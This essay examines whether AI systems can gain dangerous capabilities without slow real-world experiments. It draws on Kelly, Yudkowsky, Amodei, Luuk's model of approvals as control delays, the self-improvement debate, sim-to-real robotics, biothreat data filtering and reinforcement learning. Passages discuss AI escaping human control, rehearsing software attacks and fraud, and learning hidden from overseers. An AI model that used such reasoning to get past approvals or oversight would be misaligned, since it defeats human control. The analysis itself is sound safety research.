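Even when a theorem requires the learner to act, the learner does not have to act in the real world. The mathematics treats an environment as a rule that determines what follows each action in each situation, so the proof applies equally to a simulator that follows the same rule. Ross and colleagues' kart and Mario programs did all their practice inside video games. But a real simulator will follow a somewhat different rule from the world it represents, and none of these theorems guarantees that a developer can make the difference small enough. Claim 2 therefore depends on how good particular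 simulators are.

The theorems also measure practice in steps and rounds instead of days. One version of DAgger's guarantee needs on the order of u²T² runs. For T = 100 steps and u = 1, that is about 10,000 runs, or a million steps, ignoring constants. At the kart's five steps a second, a million steps would take about 56 hours. A faster simulator or many copies running at once would shorten this, but practice would take extremely long if each result took a week to arrive.

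## How fast experience can be gathered

Claim 3 is that the real-world learning must take a long time. The time required depends on how many trials a system needs, how long each result takes to arrive, and how many trials can run at once. A system that needs a great deal of experience could still get it in an afternoon if results arrive quickly and enough trials run at once.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

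In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against "thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from online laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a machine that builds further machines. Kelly says nobody can discover how a cell ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for the cell's metabolism. He argues that faster simulations would not remove this delay, because someone would still have to check the simulated cell against a real one. He makes the same point about physics, where he says people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would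 learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion, so his argument does not cover harms that people already know how to cause. Part of the scenario he attacked has also become more plausible. The program AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes without a new experiment for each one. It learned from structures that experimenters had measured over decades, so it needed those experiments, but they were finished before AlphaFold existed.

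A few months before Kelly's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made nearly the opposite case in a short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars begin to change brightness one at a time, about once a second, and humanity records the pattern. After a month and a half it has about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to encode a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third, by which time physicists have worked out most of the physics of the universe the pictures show. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

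One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty ideal yes-or-no observations are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A reasoner that ruled out only a quarter of the possibilities each time would need about 72. Human scientists often need far more observations than that, so the number people need is a poor guide to how few are necessary.

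But a story cannot show how close a real system could come to this minimum. Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A film of an apple, for example, does not show whether a drug damages the liver. He claims only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration after three frames, not that the frames would establish it. Newton's law fits the apple just as well and is simpler, so choosing between the two theories requires other observations, such as the bending of starlight near the sun.

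The humans in Yudkowsky's story eventually escape the aliens' control, partly by ordering proteins from the aliens' laboratories and persuading an alien to mix the vials. The escape takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for the humans. Even these humans need someone to do physical work for them, but they need very little of it because they have so long to plan each step.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

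In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world almost instantly and the view that it would add little. He asks how much more intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and gives the example of an air force short of planes, which gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints that people and laws impose, and the laws of physics. He adds in a footnote that the physical world also limits how fast a system can learn, whether within a task or through further training.

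This gives Claim 3 less support than it may seem to, because Amodei still expects fast progress. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat and revise them a certain number of times. But he thinks many discoveries came late because nobody had the idea, rather than because an experiment was missing. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

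Amodei also says much of the slowness of drug trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many patients. Larger effects become clear much sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two might have been enough. Many of an attacker's experiments also have very clear results, since a stolen password either opens an account or does not.

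Slow cell growth delays everyone, but the limits that people impose do not stop criminals, and Amodei expects only an AI with good values to respect them.

### A model of learning by trial

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this kind of argument into a mathematical model. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r is productive, meaning that testing one of them leads to an improvement. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

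β + (1 − β)r.

Every test takes the same fixed time, whoever chooses it. If a more intelligent agent has skill βH and a less intelligent one has skill βL, the more intelligent agent finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

M = [βH + (1 − βH)r] / [βL + (1 − βL)r].

Suppose βH = 0.9, βL = 0.1 and r = 0.1. Then M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. The better agent needs about 1.1 tests for each success, and the other needs about 5.3. If half of the hypotheses are productive (r = 0.5), M falls to 1.7, because random guessing works fairly well. As productive hypotheses become very rare, M approaches βH/βL, which is 9 here. In this model, the better agent's advantage can't exceed that ratio, however hard the problem is.

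However, M is only a ratio and doesn't measure how long learning takes. If ten successes have to follow one another, the better agent needs about 11 tests and the other about 53. With one-hour tests, the better agent takes about 11 hours and the other a little over two days. With six-month tests, they take about five and a half years and 26 years. The ratio is the same in both cases, but Claim 3 looks right only when the tests take six months.

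Luuk also ran simulations with 100 hypotheses that might be productive and 900 that never were. The agent could test some only after confirming others, and it began with 10% of the possible knowledge. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. In further versions, ten important steps required approval, which raised the time for each to 20 units in the digital case and 500 in the physical case. The table gives the average time until an agent had made every improvement it could find.

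| Luuk's simulation | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time in the physical version and 9.4 in the digital one. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, so the agent needed about nine tests in both versions. The gap therefore mostly reflects the times that Luuk assigned to the tests, although he also made the physical problem more complicated in other ways. Nine tests would take nine minutes if each lasted a minute, but four and a half years if each lasted six months.

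Luuk concludes that approvals slow intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms. In the digital version of the model, approvals made the better agent (β = 0.9) about five times slower and the other (β = 0.1) only 1.6 times slower. In absolute terms, they delayed the better agent less, by 41 units of time compared with 56, and it still finished in about a third of the other's time.

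Luuk accepts that his argument is much weaker for purely digital work, where trials can run quickly and in parallel. His examples of fast routes include financial transfers and changes to cloud systems with valid credentials. A digital target can still be slow if it has active defences or long testing delays, or if several people have to approve an important action. He recommends adding such delays deliberately, for example by requiring physical keys. He treats a system that already has the knowledge it needs as a separate case, since it has nothing to discover and its speed depends on how quickly it can get access.

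### What the model holds fixed

The fixed test time is the strongest assumption, as Luuk says. An intelligent agent could look for a faster test. Amodei suggests that AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. Luuk answers that testing the new method would also take time, but he concedes that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. If a new method takes a year to establish and cuts each later test from six months to one week, the time saved makes up for that year after about two tests.

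The simulated agent also tests one hypothesis at a time and learns only whether that one works. A real experiment can count for or against many hypotheses at once. With 1,000 candidates and one right answer, testing them singly takes about 500 tests on average, while tests that each rule out half of the candidates need about ten. This saving grows with the number of candidates, so Luuk isn't justified in treating more informative experiments as a constant-factor gain that his limit on M already covers. Such tests exist only for some problems. An engineer can often find a fault in a long circuit by testing the middle, but a wrong guess at a password rules out only that password.

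Intelligence in the model is only skill in choosing what to test next. Luuk acknowledges that real intelligence also includes applying lessons from one problem to another and planning several steps ahead. He argues that these abilities would add little, because raising β from 0.9 to 1 speeds the agent up by at most 12%. But this shows only that better selection adds little. The simulated agent can't transfer lessons, so the simulation can't measure how much transfer would help. The agent also can't choose a different goal or method that needs less testing, an option Bostrom raised in his reply to Lee about nanotechnology.

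Nobody has measured β for a human scientist or an AI system. The limit of 9 follows from choosing 0.9 and 0.1. If people's skill were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 90. The model helps separate the number of tests from the time each one takes, but we cannot use it to estimate how long any actual capability would take to learn.

### Calendar time and accumulated experience

A person gains one day of experience per day, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once. If 30,000 copies run for a day, they accumulate about 82 years of running time. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies, each reading and writing at 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI system might therefore need fewer than ten calendar years to learn a skill that takes a person ten years.

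How much the copies help depends on how many of the tests have to wait for earlier results. Suppose a project needs W tests, each taking time t, and the longest chain in which every test depends on the one before has D tests. With N copies, the project takes at least

t × (the larger of W/N and D).

One agent would need almost 14 months to run 10,000 one-hour tests. If the longest chain of tests that each depend on the previous result is ten, a thousand agents could finish in ten hours. Even 30,000 agents would need ten hours, because the tests in the chain must run one after another. If each test takes six months, the same chain takes five years however many agents there are.

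Copies can also make up for poor judgement. In Luuk's digital simulation, the less skilled agent was slow because it wasted so many tests on useless hypotheses. A thousand copies could have tested nearly everything available at each stage at once, which would have removed much of the better agent's advantage. Luuk likewise expects massive trial and error to win where testing is cheap and fast. But he argues that in the physical world, running more experiments at once doesn't make any single experiment shorter, and it requires equipment and permission.

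A drug trial that follows 1,000 patients for six months collects 500 patient-years of data, but it can't show what happens to anyone in the seventh month. A company could test many drugs at the same time and learn about all of them after six months, but if the results suggest a better drug, testing that one takes another six months.

Pooling also requires the copies to try different things, since 30,000 agents that make the same mistake learn little more than one would. The agents or their developer must then combine the findings. The agents can leave notes for one another as they work, or the developer can train a model on records of all their attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Coding problems suit pooling well because each agent can have its own copy of the software and the tests return results in seconds or minutes. Self-driving companies similarly pool data from many cars, though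 each car still has to drive its miles at normal speed.

Experience is harder to pool when copies of an AI share one target. A country has only one economy to test a new tax on. A company's security staff may react to the first few attacks, so later attempts face a different defence. A negotiator who needs an official's trust can't build six months' worth of it by sending 180 copies to meet the official on the same day. Copies attempting fraud can pool experience more easily because each can try a different stranger.

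Pooling experience also makes learning inside a developer's company easier to miss, since 82 years of practice can fit into one day.

### Can self-improvement remove the limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world learning to stay slow even if AI research speeds up. Their original 2025 essay compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated rounds of practice, learning from the results of each. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving could increase from one round to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the social harm from experimenting on people to set hard limits.

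The writer Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project. The same group produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any limit the world itself sets on how fast driving can be learned must therefore be loose. He blames the slow progress of self-driving cars on how much data they needed, and sees no reason why AI systems should stop becoming more data-efficient when they reach the human level.

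Alexander's example shows that two decades is not the minimum for learning to drive, though it leaves out the childhood that came before the lessons. Learning to drive is also different from showing that a driver is safe. Serious accidents are rare, so showing that a car seldom causes one takes a great deal of driving. A company needs that evidence before it can responsibly remove the human driver, but an attacker doesn't need evidence of safety before acting.

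He makes a similar point about social knowledge. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how efficiently a system would have to learn to get something useful from them. If there are 300 million and each lasts five minutes, they total more than 2,800 years every day. This is experience from ordinary use, as Claim 3 requires, but it doesn't take long to collect. A system could learn more from it about how people respond to a chatbot than about how a tax would affect employment, because the effect on employment would still take months or years to observe.

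The larger disagreement is about self-improvement. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and think the resulting systems would make most current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. They expect AI companies to benefit first, because these companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. They argue that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

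In their reply in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that external limits would restrain even a self-improving system. They did not respond point by point because they thought Alexander had misidentified the disagreement. They expect the effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly.

These external limits include physical delays and rules that people enforce. A better AI system can't make cells grow faster in an ordinary culture, although it might need fewer cultures. Amodei partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. He expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the new systems achieve.

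Rules and approvals are less reliable limits, since they work only as long as people follow them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external", so their view is partly a recommendation. Alexander notes that people already bypass institutions. A hospital may spend months buying and installing software that warns of sepsis, but he cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through such a process.

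For Claim 3, this means the case for slow learning is strongest when a harm depends on a chain of slow physical experiments whose results nobody has yet. The case is much weaker for software attacks, which an attacker can often rehearse on a copy of the software without anyone's approval.

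## Robots that practise in simulation

A program can practise riding a bicycle in simulation, much as it can practise a software attack, if someone programs the physics. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) did this with a simulated bicycle, and more recent experiments have transferred the skill from the simulator to real machines.

### How a program learned to ride

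Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the task of balancing a bicycle. At each step the program received five numbers: the angle of the handlebars, how fast they were turning, how far the bicycle was leaning, and the speed and acceleration of the lean. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the weight to one side, from nine possible combinations, without being given Polanyi's rule about steering towards the lean. The reward was −1 if the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. To succeed, the program had to balance for 1,000 seconds, in which time the bicycle covered 2.8 km.

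The learning method, Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it changes the estimate by

α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Randløv set the learning rate α to 0.5 and γ, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.99. Suppose that all the estimates are still zero when the bicycle falls. The estimate for the last action then drops by 0.5. The fall also counts against earlier actions, by a share that shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 with each step back (0.95 is the λ in the method's name). The estimate for an action ten steps before the fall therefore drops by about 0.27. After many falls, the estimates show which actions tend to end badly from which positions.

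In the first 151 trials, the longest ride was only 7 metres and took about two and a half seconds. Randløv and Alstrøm followed the learning over 8,000 trials and averaged the results of 40 learners. Randløv later cut the learning time roughly in half by making the program more likely to repeat sequences of actions that had worked before. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes how the 1998 program used two neural networks to reach a point 1,000 metres away, one to keep the bicycle balanced and one to steer towards the target.

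Thousands of falls that would injure a child take only computing time in a simulator. However, this bicycle existed only as equations, so the experiment did not show whether a skill learned this way would work on a road.

### From the simulator to a real bicycle

Engineers call the next step simulation-to-reality transfer, which means taking a skill learned in simulation and using it in the physical world with little or no further training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CycleRL* with a riderless 25 kg bicycle that balances by steering alone.

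The researchers first built a model of the bicycle, including its motors and sensors, in a physics simulator. They then wrote a reward that gave the network controlling the bicycle points for staying upright and for matching a commanded speed and direction, and deducted points for large or jerky movements. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network over many simulated rides. The researchers then copied the trained network to a computer on the real bicycle, where it chose commands 50 times a second.

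The simulator is always slightly wrong about the real machine. A network that practises with a single set of physical values may come to depend on those values, so engineers vary them during training, which they call domain randomisation. If θ stands for all the physical values together, ordinary training maximises the reward for one θ. Randomised training instead maximises

the average, over all θ in a chosen range, of the total reward when the physics is θ.

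Liu and colleagues varied the bicycle's mass from 15 to 45 kg, the height of its centre of gravity from 50 to 80 cm, and the friction of its tyres from 0.5 to 1.2. They also added errors to the sensor readings and started the rides at different speeds and angles. The network did not receive the value of θ, so it had to learn to steer in a way that worked across the whole range. The real bicycle's mass of 25 kg and centre of gravity at 65 cm were well inside these ranges. If the simulator is good enough, the real bicycle will behave like one of the variants the network has already ridden in simulation.

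The practice was also fast. The simulator ran 16,384 bicycles at once and computed over 700,000 steps a second, equal to nearly four hours of riding. The network's performance levelled off after about 50 million steps, or some 280 hours of riding, which the simulator could produce in little more than a minute at full speed.

The network could still balance the real bicycle, but less reliably and precisely than in simulation. It kept its balance in 95% of real rides, compared with 99.9% in simulation, so failures rose from one ride in a thousand to one in twenty. (The paper's introduction gives 99.9% as the real-world figure, but its own comparison of the two contradicts this.) The largest lean from which the bicycle could reliably recover fell from 28 to 20 degrees, and its steering error rose from 1.15 to 2.04 degrees, which Liu and colleagues attribute to sensor noise that they had not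 modelled. Still, the real bicycle could stay up for more than half an hour.

A human operator or a lane-following camera system gave the network a target speed and direction. The network had learned to balance and steer, but it did not have to make eye contact with drivers at junctions, the part of cycling that Collins thought machines could not learn.

### A bicycle that jumps

The Robotics and AI Institute, a research organisation funded by Hyundai, built a more athletic machine called the Ultra Mobility Vehicle. It combines the frame of a child's bicycle with a heavy upper body that motors can move quickly up, down and sideways. The RAI Institute's video *Stunting with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows it driving, jumping and balancing on the spot. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes its training.

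Four separate networks learned to drive, to hop and ride on the back wheel, to do front flips, and to jump onto a table. All four learned in simulation, where the researchers varied the robot's mass, friction, motor strength and delays and pushed it at random. A practice run ended immediately if the robot landed too fast or used too much power, so the networks learned to stay within the hardware's limits before they could damage it.

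All these skills worked on the real robot without further training. It could drive backwards, which is harder to keep stable than driving forwards, and jump onto a table a metre high. It turned on the spot by repeatedly lifting its front wheel and setting it down a little to one side, a technique that nobody had designed and that emerged during practice. The network learned the flip less independently, by imitating a movement that another control program had computed. The robot couldn't have performed that movement exactly, so the network had to find a version the robot could perform.

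The researchers still relied on measurements from the real world. In their laboratory, cameras tracked reflective markers on the robot's body, and a computer combined this data with readings from the robot's own sensors to work out its position and speed. The robot has estimated both by itself outdoors, but the published results come from tests with the cameras, which Bokser and colleagues were still working to replace.

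The researchers also recorded 15 jumps in a row. The robot followed almost the same path each time on the way up, and its paths varied most just after it dropped off the table and hit the floor. The researchers attribute this variation to the difficulty of estimating the robot's position after an impact and to differences between simulated and real impacts.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

While a robot is in the air, well-known equations describe its motion, and small errors in its simulated mass or shape cause small errors in its path. Landing is harder to simulate because the forces are large and brief. An object that falls one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. If it stops in 10 milliseconds, its average deceleration is about 45 times that of gravity, compared with about 23 times if it stops in 20 milliseconds. A simulator that is off by 10 milliseconds in how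 long the tyre takes to flatten can therefore be off by a factor of two in the force.

Friction causes a similar problem. A tyre grips until the sideways force exceeds a limit, and then it slides. Near that limit, a small error in the friction value determines whether the simulated tyre grips or slides. Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because a few numbers describe the position of a rigid box, but a shirt can fold in countless ways, and its layers press and slide against one another.

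Randomisation helps when the simulator has the right equations but the wrong values, and is less reliable when the simulator leaves out an effect altogether. For example, no choice of weight or friction will make a rigid simulated ball dent under a robot's feet. The range of values also has to be sensible, because a network trained on every imaginable level of friction may learn to use too much force at all of them.

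### A robot dog on a ball

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model, GPT-4, could choose the rewards and randomisation ranges that engineers usually set by trial and error. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, so its contribution is an early example of what knowledge from text can add to robot training, and newer models may add more.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the task, safety instructions, and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as short programs. The researchers trained a network in simulation with each function, using reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 used the scores to write better functions. The researchers' software then changed one physical setting at a time to find the range in which the best network still worked. GPT-4 selected which settings to randomise, and how widely, within those ranges. It produced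 16 versions of this selection, and the researchers trained a network on each and tried all 16 networks on a real robot.

In the first test, a small four-legged robot had to run along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The researchers also left out parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table gives average speeds on the real robot.

| How Ma and colleagues set up the training | Speed (m/s) |
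|---|---|
| GPT-4's rewards and settings, average of 16 networks | 1.66 |
| Rewards and settings written by human engineers | 1.32 |
| GPT-4's rewards, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| GPT-4's rewards, random settings from the tested ranges | 0.98 |
| GPT-4's rewards and settings, without the tested ranges | 0.09 |
| GPT-4's rewards without safety instructions, no randomisation | 0 |

GPT-4's settings produced a robot about 70% faster than random settings from the same ranges did. GPT-4 explained, for instance, that it had kept the bounciness of surfaces low because the task didn't involve bouncing, which is the kind of knowledge that text can supply. But without the ranges that came from simulation, 15 of the 16 networks made the robot move so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. GPT-4 could identify which quantities mattered, but it couldn't choose suitable values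 for this robot without those ranges. The zero in the last row also shows that a network can do well in simulation and still fail to make the robot walk at all in reality.

The harder test was to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball. The simulator couldn't properly represent a soft, bouncy ball, but the real robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. This comparison makes the transfer look better than it was, because the simulated robot had to cope with constant changes in the physics, while in the laboratory a loose strap connected the real robot to a person who could support it. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, the robot kept going for more than four minutes over grass and pavements, and it coped when someone kicked the ball or let the air out. A skill can therefore sometimes transfer from a simulator that models contact poorly, at least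 when the robot can keep correcting its balance.

The network that controlled the robot's legs learned to balance only from simulated practice, not from text. GPT-4 did not control the legs at any point. Ma and colleagues note that language models have difficulty writing such control programs directly because they do not explicitly reason through the physics. Real-world tests were still useful for choosing among the 16 networks, because the researchers had no good way to tell from simulation which would work best.

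### Robots that learn from real trials

Other researchers have had robots practise in the real world. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites an early example, a system called QT-Opt that used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick up objects. If each grasp took ten seconds, one robot would have needed about 67 days without a break.

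The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its robots on human demonstrations before they practise a task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot, then further demonstrations of a particular task, such as folding laundry. The robot then tried the task itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. This way of correcting the robot is a version of DAgger.

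A single score at the end of a long task does not show which movements were good. The researchers therefore trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained before success. Suppose it estimates 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it estimates 70. The expected estimate was 90, so the movements were better than expected by 20 steps. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 120, the movements were worse than expected by 30 steps. The researchers labelled the movements good or bad accordingly and trained the model on both kinds with their labels. When the robot works, the model is instructed to produce the good kind.

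On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in a row and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* reports that success with laundry rose from 60% after demonstrations alone to over 90% after several rounds of practice. These laundry figures may be unreliable, because the review also says the method discards failed attempts, whereas Amin and colleagues train on them.

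These results show that real-world practice improves a robot that has learned from demonstrations. They do not show that simulated practice would have failed, because the gains were measured against the same model before it practised, not against a model that practised in a simulator. But the tasks involved laundry, liquids and cardboard that bends and sticks together, all of which simulators represent badly, so simulated practice might have failed.

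Robots learning from real trials still had human help in October 2026. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies how 96 robots can pool what they learn. One of its comparison methods is adapted from Physical Intelligence's. This version starts from a model trained on demonstrations and corrections, and it continues to use human corrections as the fleet gathers data. It also needs a separate network to judge progress on each task, whereas the original used one network for all tasks.

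Pooling experience from many robots speeds up real-world practice, but simulation is still much faster. In an hour, 96 robots can gather at most 96 hours of experience, while Liu and colleagues' simulator, running on a graphics card, could produce about 14,000 hours of cycling.

### Claims 1 and 2 for bodily skill

Claim 1, that text alone is not enough, is well supported for movement. None of these robots learned to balance, jump or fold from text, and GPT-4's advice was nearly useless until simulated trials had narrowed down the numbers. Demonstrations don't count as text here, because they record the movements themselves.

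Claim 2 is false for balancing a bicycle, at least as a general statement. Liu and colleagues and Bokser and colleagues trained their networks entirely in simulation before the networks rode a real bicycle. A defender of the claim could rightly reply that building the simulators took a great deal of contact with the real world, since engineers had to find out what the parts weighed and how the motors behaved, and then test the result. But the networks did not need to repeat that work. Once engineers have built a good simulator, they can train any number of networks in it before any of them controls a machine.

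Claim 2 is more plausible for cloth, liquids and other things that bend, stick or spill. But the obstacle is the quality of today's simulators, and Bokser and colleagues are already trying to train with more varied and realistic ones. A laboratory robot that had to pour liquids and handle soft materials would face problems more like making espresso than riding a bicycle, so for now it would probably need some practice with the real materials.

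## Where language models get their abilities

A language model can gain abilities from text, from practice in training environments, and from records of how people use it or its predecessors. Developers usually combine these sources, so a finished model's test scores do not show how much each one contributed. A few experiments estimate one source's contribution by adding or removing it while keeping the rest of the training the same.

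### Removing a subject from the text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch and removed documents about dual-use biology, knowledge that has peaceful uses but could also help someone build a weapon, from the training text of some. The researchers wanted a safer way to publish models, since anyone can alter a model once its parameters are public. Their experiment also shows what a model lacks when its training text leaves out a subject.

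The researchers used an existing language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. Software then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the higher-quality text used at the end. In milder versions, a second program checked flagged documents and kept those it classed as harmless. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models.

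The researchers tested the models with four-option questions on subjects such as virology. A model could score 46% on the public version of this test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare the options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

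| Test by O'Brien and colleagues | All text | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options visible | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| Everyday physical common sense | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 55.8 | 55.9 |

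Guessing would score 25% on average. The filter removed the model's whole advantage over guessing in the harder format, and a little over two-fifths of the advantage when the options were visible. Some of the remaining advantage may reflect tricks for choosing between answers. The model's other abilities hardly changed. The researchers also gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points on the biology test, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

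Restoring the knowledge through further training was hard. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text. The filtered models needed over ten times as much of this training to recover the knowledge as models that had learned it before other methods suppressed it.

Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still find an answer in a technical passage, a skill they could learn from the training text that remained after filtering. Millions of documents let a model practice following an explanation, whereas a specific fact may appear in only a few.

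So text is a major source of factual knowledge, and a model that lacks a fact can use it within seconds of a user or a web search providing it, without any experience in the world. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the information with a search tool could do so without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Their test measures only knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure, and it used small models without tools. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against Claim 1, which concerns skill.

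### Practice on tasks that a program can check

Much of the practice that developers now add after pretraining uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with automatic tests. A program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to read the answers.

The model's goal in this training is to maximise

the average, over all practice problems, of the probability that its answer is right.

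The model attempts each problem several times, and a common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each correct attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less probable, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining therefore has to give good answers some probability before practice can help, as *The Coverage Principle* proves.

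The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. For one version, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model began to write long chains of reasoning, trying several approaches and rechecking its work. DeepSeek had rewarded only the results, so it looked as if the model had discovered these habits through practice, much as AlphaZero had discovered new chess strategies. R1 started a dispute about what this kind of practice does.

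### Does practice add abilities or make them reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions of the same models that had also practised on checkable tasks. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

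1 − (1 − p)^k.

The practised versions did better when each model had only one attempt. Two of them led by nearly 30 percentage points on a hard mathematics test. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its practised version when each had 128 attempts.

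Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. On average, it solves one problem on the first attempt and about 92 within 256 attempts at each. Practice then raises its chance to 50% on 80 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 20. The model is now much more reliable, solving an average of 40 problems on the first attempt, but also narrower, because it can never solve more than 80.

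Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The result was similar in coding, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. They also found that the pretrained models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the practised models wrote. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could extend the range of problems it solves.

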